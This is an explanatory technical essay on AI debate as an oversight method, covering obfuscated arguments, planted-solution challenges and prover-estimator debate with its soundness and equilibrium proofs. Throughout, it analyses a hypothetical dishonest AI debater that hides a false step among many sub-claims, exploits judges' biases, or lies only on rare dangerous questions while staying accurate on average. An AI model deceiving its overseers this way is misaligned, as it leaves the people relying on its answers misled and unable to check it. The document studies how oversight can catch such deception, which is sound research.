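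*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses the possible objection that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable version. It appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so on this view people could check a longer version of whatever the AI does. But that version can still be far too long for a debater to write out. If an AI takes 10,000 steps and the human-checkable version takes the cube of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. A model may also have learned shortcuts from a vast number of training examples, and a full justification might have to go through all those examples.

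The model also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately on any query, which the researchers acknowledge may overestimate AI systems. The model treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so if most people would misread a clause, the debater who predicts the misreading wins. Allowing for random disagreement helps when people are right on average, but not when they share a mistake. The researchers left open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some limited set of queries.

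### How recursion brings obfuscation back

Alice could avoid writing a trillion steps by writing the AI's short version first and expanding only what Bob disputes. To study this idea, Brown-Cohen and Irving added a second oracle, D, which represents what the debaters know through their own learned shortcuts. H still represents human judgement. Either oracle may answer "I don't know", but D can answer everything H can, and more. Brown-Cohen and Irving also assume that each of D's answers can be explained in steps that people can judge, though the explanation may be long.

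Suppose the AI's version has 1,000 steps, each relying on D, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain in human terms. A complete human-checkable transcript would have a million steps. With one level of recursion, the debate would go as follows:

1. Alice writes the 1,000 steps of the AI's version.
2. Bob names one that is wrong.
3. Alice writes the 1,000-step explanation of that step alone.
4. Bob names an error in the explanation, and the judge checks it with at most one human judgement.

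Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The reduction grows with more levels, because k levels of t steps each require about k × t steps instead of tᵏ.

The protocol fails when D doesn't know the answers. Alice can write "yes" or "no" at every step where the truthful entry would be "I don't know". If exactly one of her 1,000 entries is false, Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong without knowing which entry to name. To find it, he would have to expand all 1,000 explanations, which takes a million steps, so the protocol no longer saves computation. This happens in the RSA example, where Alice denies that any of 1,000 ranges contains a prime factor.

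In the single-oracle model, Bob could evaluate any step with as little computation as Alice needed to write it. The second oracle removes this guarantee, so the proof that honesty wins no longer holds.

Some obfuscation may be easier to handle. One commenter on the post suggested that weak forms are common. For example, Alice might be asked for the best plan and give one she knows more work could improve. Bob can often expose this if he has more time to look for a better plan. Factoring is harder because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

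### Challenges with planted solutions

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a way to catch Alice when she claims knowledge she doesn't have. In the RSA example, Bob multiplies two large primes and shows only the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He then asks the copy the kind of question Alice claims she can answer, such as whether the new number has a factor in a certain range. If the copy answers, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, where he can prove any error because he knows the primes. If it says "I don't know", he has to return to the original transcript and name a step there.

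The challenge works only if Bob can create a question together with a hidden solution, which Brown-Cohen and Irving call a trapdoor, and Alice can't distinguish his question from those that arise naturally in the debate. Otherwise, she could plead ignorance only on the planted questions.

Bob can't always create such a question. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Suppose the task is to find, for a given x, a w such that hashing x and w together gives a fixed output, such as all zeros. To plant a solution, Bob would have to find a suitable pair himself, which is as hard as the problem he wants to pose. If the question may instead specify any output y, Bob can easily plant a solution by picking x and w at random and using their hash as y. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell his question from a random one.

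This suggested a general rule for making planting easy: consider only subjects where each kind of question and its opposite are about equally common. Bob could pick any question and any proposed solution, run the check, and pose either the question or its opposite, depending on which the solution satisfies. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly determine whether a network contains a route between two points of at most a given length, but determining whether it contains a longer route that never visits a point twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The rule would therefore require the debaters to answer questions they cannot solve.

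Another participant raised a more basic objection. The fresh copy of Alice can always say "I don't know", even if Alice claimed to know the answers to similar questions in the debate. Under the proposed rules, Bob then has to choose a step from the original transcript, which is the problem he started with. The judge could count the copy's ignorance against Alice, but Bob could then defeat an honest Alice by planting questions harder than any she had claimed to answer. To prevent both, the judge would need assurance that the planted questions are about as hard as the original ones. The reply was that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through", because nobody had found a useful way to formalise that similarity. It also mentioned a different protocol with better properties. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscation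 by restricting the arguments that can win.

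## Prover-estimator debate: rules, rewards and the soundness proof

In an obfuscated argument, Bob knows that one of Alice's steps is wrong but can't tell which, and the older rules still require him to name one. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, drops this requirement. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and must say whether it is too low or too high.

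This moves the burden of finding the flaw from Bob to Alice. In the recursive debates of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Bob chose where the debate went next and lost if he chose badly. Now Alice chooses, and if neither of them can find the flaw, she can't point to a probability that is clearly off. Giving every step a small chance of being wrong is therefore a good reply in the new game, though it lost under Barnes and Christiano's rules. As one of their readers noted about a physics example, somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false could have given the same probabilities.

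Similarly, a code reviewer may struggle to find the bug in a large change to a program, but can more easily guess from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) imagine a change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function, which is probably full of bugs, though even its author may not know where. Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims that the parts work, and she has no reliable way to show that any of these probabilities is too low.

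The rules below come from the corrected paper of July 23, 2026. The 2025 version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. In that version, Bob could estimate each sub-claim assuming he knew the answers to the earlier ones. He now gives a joint probability distribution over all the answers.

### The rules of one debate

Before the debate starts, the debaters know the rule for deciding a claim from the answers to its sub-claims. For example, a claim might be true if all its sub-claims are true, or if most of them are. The debaters also know the depth d, which is how many times they will split a claim before the judge can check what is left, and the parameter ρ, which limits how sensitive an honest argument may be to its parts.

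The debate opens with a bet on the question itself:

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no".
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
3. A random draw that neither debater controls comes up "yes" with Bob's probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1).

The debaters then play d rounds. Each round starts with a disputed claim and the probability p that Bob has already assigned to it.

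1. Alice says that p is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible pattern of true and false sub-claims. There are 2^q patterns.
4. A random draw picks one pattern according to Bob's probabilities. Let v be 1 if the claim would be true under that pattern, and 0 if it would be false.
5. Alice receives stake × s × (v − p), where s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
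6. She picks one sub-claim, which becomes the claim in dispute. Its p is the total probability of the patterns in which it is true.

After the last round, Alice says once more whether p is too low, too high or about right, and the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The same formula gives her reward, with the judge's verdict as v. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum.

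The stakes grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the opening is worth 1/256, the three rounds are worth 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final check is worth 1. An honest Alice can therefore recover the reward she loses early, when Bob's false estimates happen to agree with one another, if he is caught later.

In every round before the final check, the formula compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. Alice is rewarded for predicting whether the implied probability will be higher or lower. She must predict this before Bob sees the sub-claims, so she is betting that her split will expose an inconsistency in his estimates. A human judges only once per debate, at the final check.

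Each claim at the bottom concerns a small part of a complete proof that is too long to write out. As a further safeguard in the final check, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies that part, and the judge evaluates it. This forces all of Alice's possible answers at the bottom to come from one fixed proof, as cross-examination does.

### Ten sub-claims, one of them false

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no", and both debaters know this. Alice says "yes" and supports it with ten sub-claims that would all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Let d = 1, so the judge checks the sub-claim Alice picks, and let ρ = 4.

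Bob first says the probability of "yes" is 0. When he sees the sub-claims, he gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten patterns in which exactly one sub-claim is false. Each sub-claim is true in nine of these patterns, so it has a probability of 0.9. Alice says "too low" throughout.

| Stage | Stake | Bob's p | What happens | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/16 | 0 | The draw comes up "no" | 0 |
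| Round | 1/4 | 0 | Every pattern makes the claim false | 0 |
| Final check | 1 | 0.9 | The sub-claim is true nine times in ten | +0.1 nine times, −0.9 once |

Her average reward in the final check is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" would reverse the signs and also average 0. If she had answered "no" at the start, she would have received 1/16 in the opening.

In the older recursive debate, Alice states that all ten sub-claims are true and Bob has to challenge one. He picks a true one nine times in ten, so the judge finds nothing wrong and Alice wins. Her lie succeeds almost as often as the truth would. With a second level of splitting, it succeeds 99 times in 100.

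In the new game a second level doesn't help her. Suppose she picks a sub-claim with p = 0.9 and splits it into ten more, again hiding any flaw. Bob gives probability 0.9 to all ten being true together, and 0.01 to each pattern with exactly one false. The draw makes the disputed sub-claim true 90% of the time, matching his earlier estimate. Each new sub-claim has a probability of 0.99, so betting "too low" in the final check gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero.

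Bob has to estimate the probabilities of the sub-claims jointly. If he rated each one independently at 0.9, his estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true (0.9¹⁰), although he had said that the claim was certainly false. Alice would then earn about 0.09 on average in that round by saying "too low", more than she could get by telling the truth.

Bob can't win every debate by spreading doubt, though. If all ten sub-claims were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time he rated one at 0.9. She can also gain from partial knowledge. Suppose she can tell that the false sub-claim is always among the last five. She can then pick one of the first five, say "too low", and gain 0.1 every time. To prevent this, Bob has to give the first five a probability of 1 and the others 0.8. He needs to use every clue that Alice could use against him, but he doesn't need to know where the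 flaw is.

### Probabilities that pass for the truth

The soundness proof makes this requirement precise with an idea from forecasting research. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or the results of coin tosses weighted by the program's predictions. If the board can't tell which it has received, the predictions are outcome indistinguishable.

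Such predictions can be far from the truth. Suppose half of the patients are already certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two halves apart. A program that gives everybody a 50% chance of survival passes the audit, although every prediction is off by 50 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues point out that one can therefore learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will reveal. This is a drawback for someone who wants to understand nature, but such a model is enough for Bob, because Alice is the inspector and the game rewards her only for errors she can detect.

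In the debate, a case is a position, consisting of the question, the claim in dispute, its sub-claims and Bob's earlier probability. The outcome is a pattern of true and false sub-claims. A test is any small computation that looks at a position, a pattern and Bob's stated probabilities, may consult Alice a few times, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every such test satisfies

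|average result on the true patterns − average result on patterns drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ.

The averages are taken over all the positions that can arise from a given distribution of questions. On any single question the false sub-claim is fixed, and Alice may happen to pick a true one and gain 0.1. Bob guarantees that she can't do this often enough to profit over many questions.

### From indistinguishability to a bound on Alice's reward

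Alice's reward in a round depends only on the position, the drawn pattern and her own choices, so it is one of the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can therefore bound the reward in two steps.

They begin by replacing the pattern drawn from Bob's probabilities with the true pattern. Because the reward is a test, its average changes by less than δ. With the true pattern, v equals 1 exactly when the disputed claim really is true, so the reward becomes

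stake × s × (truth of the claim − p).

This is a bet on whether the probability Bob gave the claim in the previous round was above or below the truth. That probability was part of his distribution over that round's sub-claims, so the bet tests that distribution, and Alice's average gain from the bet is also less than δ. Together the two steps limit her average gain to less than 2δ in each round. In the final check the judge supplies the truth directly, so only the second step is needed.

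This leaves the opening reward. Alice receives it when a draw from Bob's probability matches her answer, and by the same reasoning this happens about as often as her answer is correct. Adding everything up gives the soundness theorem. For every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob such that

Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is the sum of the small errors, roughly 2dδ. If she lies on 30% of questions, she can earn at most 0.7/ρ^(d+1) plus η. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument can count on 1/ρ^(d+1).

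The proof covers deliberate obfuscation because it doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable or her sub-claims to be answerable. It does require the judge's verdicts to be correct. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and picks among them, so she could exploit this bias. Bob could try to predict the judge's verdicts instead of the truth, but biased verdicts may contradict one another. Alice could then catch him either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue.

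### Why a small strategy for Bob exists

The argument so far assumes that Bob has suitable probabilities. He could get them by working out every true answer, but this might take exponential time, and then the protocol would be no better than the 2018 game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to show that a much smaller computation is enough.

The proof uses online gradient descent, a method for making a series of predictions when an opponent chooses the penalty for each one after seeing it. After each penalty, the method moves the prediction a small step in the direction that would have reduced that penalty. Over T steps, the method's average penalty exceeds that of any fixed prediction by at most a constant divided by √T, however the opponent behaves.

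To construct Bob's strategy for one round, the proof fixes Alice's strategy and proceeds as follows:

1. Let Bob give all 2^q patterns equal probability in every position.
2. Look for a test that tells his patterns from the true ones by δ or more. If there is none, stop.
3. In every position, shift Bob's probabilities by a small step towards the patterns that this test found more typical of the truth, then adjust them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
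4. Go back to step 2.

With the ten sub-claims, Bob starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 patterns of true and false, so each sub-claim has a probability of 0.5. A test that returns 1 when the third sub-claim is true does so for 90% of the true patterns but only 50% of Bob's, so the next correction favours patterns in which that sub-claim is true. Another test counts the false sub-claims and moves Bob towards patterns with exactly one. If Alice can tell that the flaw is among the last five, some test that consults her will reveal this, and Bob's probabilities will move towards 1 for the first five and 0.8 for the rest. If she can't tell anything further, no test can tell Bob's patterns from the true ones, and the procedure stops.

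It has to stop fairly soon. The penalty at each step is the gap that the test detected. If Bob had always given the true pattern, no test would ever have detected a gap, so the best fixed prediction has an average penalty of zero. By the guarantee for gradient descent, Bob's average penalty is then at most 3√(2^q/T). But the procedure continues only while some test finds a gap of at least δ, so the average can't fall below δ. It follows that

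T ≤ 9 × 2^q / δ².

For δ = 0.1, this allows at most 3,600 corrections with two sub-claims and about 920,000 with ten. The limit doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are to answer.

The final strategy is the list of tests that prompted a correction, with the direction and size of each step. To estimate probabilities in a new position, Bob starts with equal weights and applies the corrections in order. This requires running the tests, and therefore running Alice many times, but he never has to know a true answer.

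The construction goes through the debate round by round from the top, because the positions Bob meets in a round depend on what both debaters did before. This is one reason Alice's strategy has to be fixed first. If she changes it, different positions arise and different tests may succeed against Bob, so his old list of corrections may no longer work.

Bob must also be able to consult Alice. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics. In practice, he said, this would mean using the same model or similar models for both, and letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice were a very different or stronger model, she might steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't defend against.

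The complexity theorists Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a result of this kind much earlier, in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution* (2009). They showed that every function with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, has an efficiently computable "simulator". Any circuit of a fixed polynomial size has about the same correlation with the simulator as with the function. In Bob's case, the complicated function is the truth about the sub-claims, and his strategy is the simulator.

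### How large Bob has to be

The theorem gives a size for Bob's circuit of

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question and each gate of the circuit may run Alice once. The O hides a constant factor. The other factors come from different parts of the construction:

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| q · n | The size of one test |
| 2^q | The number of corrections, for a given δ |
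| 2^q | The patterns that each correction has to adjust |
| 2^q | Stating the whole distribution, one pattern at a time |
| d² / η² | The 1/δ² in the number of corrections, with δ about η/2d |

The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two sub-claims, about 33,000 for five, about a billion for ten and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. If q grew in proportion to the length of the question, Bob's circuit would be exponentially large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep q constant and let the depth grow, which still allows very large arguments.

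An earlier algorithm by Dwork and others could have reduced the dependence on the number of patterns, but the size of its construction grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies Alice might have. That logarithm is about as large as the number of weights in her network, so the factor of 2^(3q) is preferable for a model with billions of weights and a small q.

The bound on Bob's size also depends on η, which makes it grow exponentially with depth. The bound on a lying Alice's payoff is useful only if η is smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so 1/η² must be larger than ρ^(2d+2). Checking the full tree of sub-claims takes about q^d steps, and Bob's bound grows more slowly than this only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, for example, q would have to be at least 17, and 2^(3q) is then at least about 2 × 10¹⁵. This factor stops mattering in a deep enough debate, but it is hard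 to reconcile with the description of Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. The formula is only an upper limit, however, and a much smaller Bob might suffice. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, asks researchers to remove one of the factors or prove that it is necessary.

This method of proof requires some extra computation from Bob, because he has to run the tests he is trying to pass. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) observe that the 2009 simulator fools only distinguishers smaller than itself. They prove that every randomised yes-or-no function also has a simulator that fools distinguishers polynomially larger than itself. It isn't obvious that this would allow a smaller Bob, since the positions in a debate depend on his own earlier estimates. AISI lists protocols that need less computation as another open problem.

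The size of the predictor also depends on what information the tests can use. In Dwork and colleagues' setting, a predictor of size O(s/ε²) can fool, to within ε, tests of size s that are given only its prediction for the current case. If the tests can also query the predictor on other cases, the construction becomes much larger, and under a plausible hardness assumption there is no efficient alternative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' tests are of the first kind, because they are given only the probabilities that Bob has stated in the current position.

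### A strategy that exists but that nobody knows how to find

The gradient descent procedure can't be run, because step 2 compares Bob's patterns with the true ones, which requires the true answers to the sub-claims. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows these answers, and in general they take exponential time to compute. Anyone who could run the procedure could answer the original question without a debate.

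The theorem therefore proves that some circuit of that size lets Bob hold Alice to the bound, but it gives no feasible method for finding that circuit. When Brown-Cohen and Irving write that Bob can "efficiently produce" the right probabilities, they mean that the circuit is efficient to run once it has been found.

AISI thinks the exponential-time step is probably unavoidable in general and asks for a proof or a counterexample, as well as natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time method would work. In a comment on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau asked whether Barnes doubted the result because the mere existence of small circuits might be too weak to matter in practice. She replied that her concern was the honest arguments that the protocol rejects.

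In practice, training would have to find Bob's strategy by trial and error, with much less feedback than the procedure in the proof, which compares Bob with the truth about every sub-claim in every position. A real debate provides one human verdict, about the last claim, and otherwise only checks whether Bob is consistent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's "in a potentially complicated way", so a Bob who has learned to hold one Alice to the bound may need retraining when she changes.

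## What prover-estimator debate guarantees at equilibrium

The soundness theorem shows that Bob can hold a lying Alice to a low average payoff. This rewards honesty only if an honest Alice can earn more, which depends on how much small errors in the parts of her argument weaken the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, which they call the argument's stability.

### How far small doubts can spread

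Bob's marginal probability for sub-claim i, written pᵢ, is the total he gives to the patterns in which it is true. Let zᵢ be 1 if the sub-claim really is true and 0 if it is false. A split is ρ-stable if, for every distribution that Bob might give,

P(the claim comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × (the largest |pᵢ − zᵢ|).

For example, with ρ = 4, if Bob's marginal probabilities are all within 5 percentage points of the truth, the claim has at most a 20% chance of coming out wrong. To deny a true claim outright, he therefore has to misstate the probability of at least one sub-claim by at least 1/ρ, which is easy to catch when ρ is small.

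Suppose the claim is a conjunction of q true steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. On his account the claim is certainly false, but his probability for each step is off by only 1/q. Such a claim therefore has ρ = q.

A claim that rests on a comfortable majority is much less fragile than a proof. Suppose a claim holds if more than half of sixty studies support it, and forty do. To make the claim false, Bob has to deny at least ten of the forty in every pattern. Even if he spreads his denials evenly, his probability for each supporting study is off by a quarter, so ρ = 4. In general, if a share s of the votes is in favour, ρ is about s/(s − ½), which is 2 for a unanimous vote, 4 for two thirds and 11 for 55%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of 50 papers out of 99, where one mistaken paper would overturn the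 result. In that case ρ is 50, and the majority is nearly as fragile as a proof.

Stability also depends on which answer is correct. If a conjunction is false because of one faulty step, Bob can make it come out true only by calling that step true, so ρ is only 1. If Alice knows which step is faulty, she has a very stable argument for "no".

### What an honest Alice can count on

Suppose Alice answers correctly, splits every claim in a ρ-stable way and knows the answer to every sub-claim. She says "too low" about true claims and "too high" about false ones, and always picks the sub-claim on which Bob's error is largest. With r = 1/ρ, the stakes are r^(d+1) in the opening, r^d in the first round, r in the last round and 1 in the final check. Let ε be Bob's error on the question itself and εₖ his error on the claim in dispute when the stake is rᵏ, so ε_d = ε.

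If Bob told the truth throughout, he would give Alice r^(d+1) in the opening and nothing afterwards. The table shows how much better he can do by lying.

| Stage | Bob's average gain from lying |
|---|---|
| Opening | r^(d+1) · ε |
| Round with stake rᵏ | at most rᵏ · (ρεₖ₋₁ − εₖ) = rᵏ⁻¹εₖ₋₁ − rᵏεₖ |
| Final check | −ε₀ |

In the opening, Bob's lie reduces the chance that the draw matches Alice's answer. In each later round, Alice earns the stake multiplied by how far Bob's estimate moves towards the truth. His error before the move is εₖ. Alice picks the sub-claim on which his error is largest, and that error is εₖ₋₁. By stability, the error implied by his new probabilities is therefore at most ρεₖ₋₁. The judge then settles the last claim, and Bob is penalized for any remaining error.

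When these gains are added up, everything Bob saves by carrying an error into the next round he pays back there. Only the opening gain and the first round's −r^d · ε are left:

Bob's total gain ≤ (r^(d+1) − r^d) · ε.

Since r is less than 1, this is negative whenever ε is above zero. Bob loses more by lying than he gains, so Alice receives at least r^(d+1), or 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, she receives at least 1/256 if Bob accepts her answer and at least 1/64 if he flatly denies it.

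This is the completeness guarantee. It holds on each question separately, averaging only over the random draws, no matter how much computing power Bob has.

### A correct argument that fails

Without stability, the calculation fails in the middle row of the table. Bob can deny the main claim, spread the error thinly over the sub-claims and remain almost perfectly consistent. The next table compares two true claims, each with sixty sub-claims, in a single-round debate with ρ = 4. In both cases Bob gives the main claim probability 0.

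| | All 60 steps must be true | More than half of 60 studies must agree, and 40 do |
|---|---|---|
| True value of ρ | 60 | 4 |
| What Bob denies in each pattern | 1 step | 10 supporting studies |
| His probability for a true sub-claim | 59/60 | 3/4 |
| Alice's total reward | about 0.017 | 0.25 |
| Her reward if Bob had accepted the claim | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In the second column, Bob's loss is four times what it would have been if he had told the truth. In the first, it is about a quarter of what it would have been, so training would teach him to dismiss a correct proof. He would give the same probabilities to a liar who had hidden one false step among sixty. With more rounds, the honest reward shrinks to 1/60^d, the chance of finding a single hidden flaw by picking sub-claims at random.

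Soundness doesn't require stability because Bob's strategy against a lying Alice only has to match the truth closely enough that she can't gain from the difference, whether or not her argument is stable. The developers therefore don't have to trust Alice to make stable arguments. If she doesn't, the protocol may fail to reward a true answer, but Bob can still keep her from gaining by giving false ones. She also needs only one stable argument for each answer. If nine of her ten arguments for an answer are unstable, training should teach her to use the tenth.

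Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by pointing out that human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many of them being exactly right. Scientists who combine the results of many studies already check for this by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. The defence is convincing for evidence of this kind but weaker for proofs, computer programs and contracts, which people have good reason to rely on even though one error can ruin them.

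### The equilibrium theorem

Together, the two guarantees show that Alice is honest on most questions in equilibrium. Write R for the honest reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), and let ε now stand for a tolerance chosen in advance. The theorem has several conditions:

- The correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that people could check step by step, though it may be far too long to write out. The judge's verdicts on its smallest parts are correct.
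- Alice has an available strategy that answers the question and every sub-claim correctly, on all but a tiny share of questions.
- The splits in that strategy are ρ-stable, again on all but a tiny share of questions.
- Bob can use strategies that consult Alice and are large enough to make η, the error term in the soundness bound, small compared with R.
- Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob replies. Each comes within α of the best available payoff, where α is also small compared with R.

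In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. For ε = 0.01, that is more than 95%.

The reasoning takes only a few steps. Suppose Alice is wrong on a share w of questions. By soundness, Bob has a reply that holds her to (1 − w)R + η. His actual reply may be worse than his best one by α, so she earns at most (1 − w)R + η + α. If she switched to the honest strategy, she would earn R, less some loss on the exceptional questions. Her current strategy is within α of the best, so

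wR ≤ η + 2α + (the loss on exceptional questions).

If η is at most εR, α is below εR, and she loses at most 2εR because of the exceptional questions, then w is less than 5ε.

The last of these allowances is stricter than it looks, because an honest Alice who is mistaken about a sub-claim can lose about 1 in the final check, which cancels her honest reward from 1/R other questions. Unless she recognises such questions, they can make up only about εR of the total. If she recognises them, she can say "about right" in every round and lose at most R each time, so the exceptions could be far more common.

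Bob has to choose his strategy after Alice because the soundness proof tailors it to one particular Alice. If he had to commit first, a dishonest Alice could search for positions that his corrections didn't cover. An honest Alice can commit first, since her guarantee holds against every Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she trains against something close to his best reply.

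The theorem's guarantee is also an average over a fixed distribution of questions. Alice may still gain by lying on any one question, so nobody can tell from her reward in a single debate whether she was right. The theorem also doesn't restrict which questions she gets wrong. If one question in a thousand is about something dangerous, Alice could lie on all of those and still be correct on more than 95% overall. If users later ask different kinds of questions, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was probably necessary, but the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has a guarantee for each question.

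The average is useful partly because developers can measure it. If Alice can't find stable arguments that she understands, her average payoff falls below the honest reward R, and developers can tell that training has failed. A payoff near R is good evidence of honesty only if Bob is playing close to his best reply, because a liar can also do well against a weak Bob.

### A reward of one in four million

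With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, the honest reward is 1/4¹¹, or about one in four million, in a game whose final check can be worth up to 1. Multiplying every reward by four million wouldn't help, because the larger stakes would grow too. The reward shrinks quickly as arguments become deeper or less stable:

| | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,048 |
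| ρ = 4 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| ρ = 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 billion |

The honest reward also determines how close training has to come to equilibrium. For ρ = 4, ten rounds and ε = 0.01, the tolerance α has to be below about two billionths. In the toy game of bluffing and checking, an Alice who bluffed in 5% of games was within 0.05 of equilibrium. In prover-estimator debate with the values above, even a tolerance of one millionth is larger than the whole honest reward, so the theorem wouldn't rule out Alice lying on every question.

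Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly 1/R debates to get a useful signal. If each of four million debates ended with one minute of human judgement, the judges would need about 70,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work for one person. As in RLHF, a model that predicts the judges' verdicts could judge most of the debates instead, but it would have to be very accurate to preserve differences this small.

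In the older recursive debate, if Bob can't locate the flaw, he may have to pick sub-claims at random. With twenty sub-claims per round and ten rounds, he would then find a single flaw about once in 10¹³ debates. In prover-estimator debate, a stable argument of the same size gives a signal more than two million times as strong.

The advantage disappears for a long proof in which every step matters. Repeatedly halving a T-step computation takes log₂ T rounds, and each split has ρ = 2 because both halves must be correct, so the honest reward is 1/(2T). The protocol can accept such a proof if developers allow for enough rounds, but for a million steps the reward is about one in two million. Checking one step at random would find a single flaw with probability one in a million, about twice as high. How much checking debate can avoid therefore depends on how fragile the argument is.

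### The correction of July 2026

The first preprint, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released in 2025, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Bob estimated the sub-claims one at a time, and a random draw settled each answer before he estimated the next. An argument was stable if changing all of these conditional probabilities by less than ε changed the probability of the main claim by less than ρε, where ρ was below 1. Bob therefore had to have less doubt about the main claim than about the sub-claims. In their announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example that if Bob is 90% sure of each sub-claim, he should be about 95% sure of the main claim.

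Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error this caused in the main theorem and fixed it by defining stability through marginal probabilities. They are now co-authors of the paper. A footnote in the corrected version only outlines the problem, but the earlier example of ten sub-claims with one hidden flaw shows how conditional probabilities can go wrong.

Suppose Bob knows that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false. In one debate out of ten, his first nine draws all come up "true", so his conditional probability for the tenth must be 0. But the draws came from his own probabilities and carry no information about which sub-claim is false, so the tenth is still true nine times in ten. Under the 2025 rules, Alice could pick it, say "too low" and gain 0.9 on average in the final check. Bob could avoid this by giving each sub-claim 0.9 whatever the draws, but then his estimates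 would again contradict his view that the claim is false. Under the corrected rules, the tenth sub-claim keeps its marginal probability of 0.9, and Alice gains nothing on average.

| | First version, 2025 | Corrected version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the definition of stability | Conditional | Marginal |
| Effect of a small error on the main claim | Must shrink | May grow by a factor of up to ρ |
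| Growth of the stakes in each round | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)), or 80 for ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½ | ρ |
| Dependence of Bob's size on q | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
| Correct answers in equilibrium | More than 1 − 4ε | More than 1 − 5ε |

The stakes had to grow so fast in the first version because its completeness proof relied on the round in which Bob was caught, where Alice's reward had to exceed all her earlier losses combined. In the corrected proof, the losses cancel from one round to the next, so the stakes need to grow only by a factor of ρ.

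The new definition is harder to satisfy in one respect, because Bob may now say that errors are correlated. Suppose nine studies support a claim and he gives each a 90% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of them is wrong is less than 0.1%. But if Bob says the studies fail five at a time, that chance rises to 18%, even though each study still has a 90% chance of being right.

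The first version included a theorem that an argument can be made stable whenever each human judgement in it has enough independent supporting evidence. The method, which goes back to von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, replaces each judgement with a majority vote and repeats the voting at every level. It doesn't produce stability under the corrected definition. For example, if each step in a ten-step conjunction is supported by nine studies, Bob can deny a random five of the nine studies behind one random step, which misstates each study by only 1/18. The argument with voting has ρ = 18, compared with ρ = 10 for the bare conjunction.

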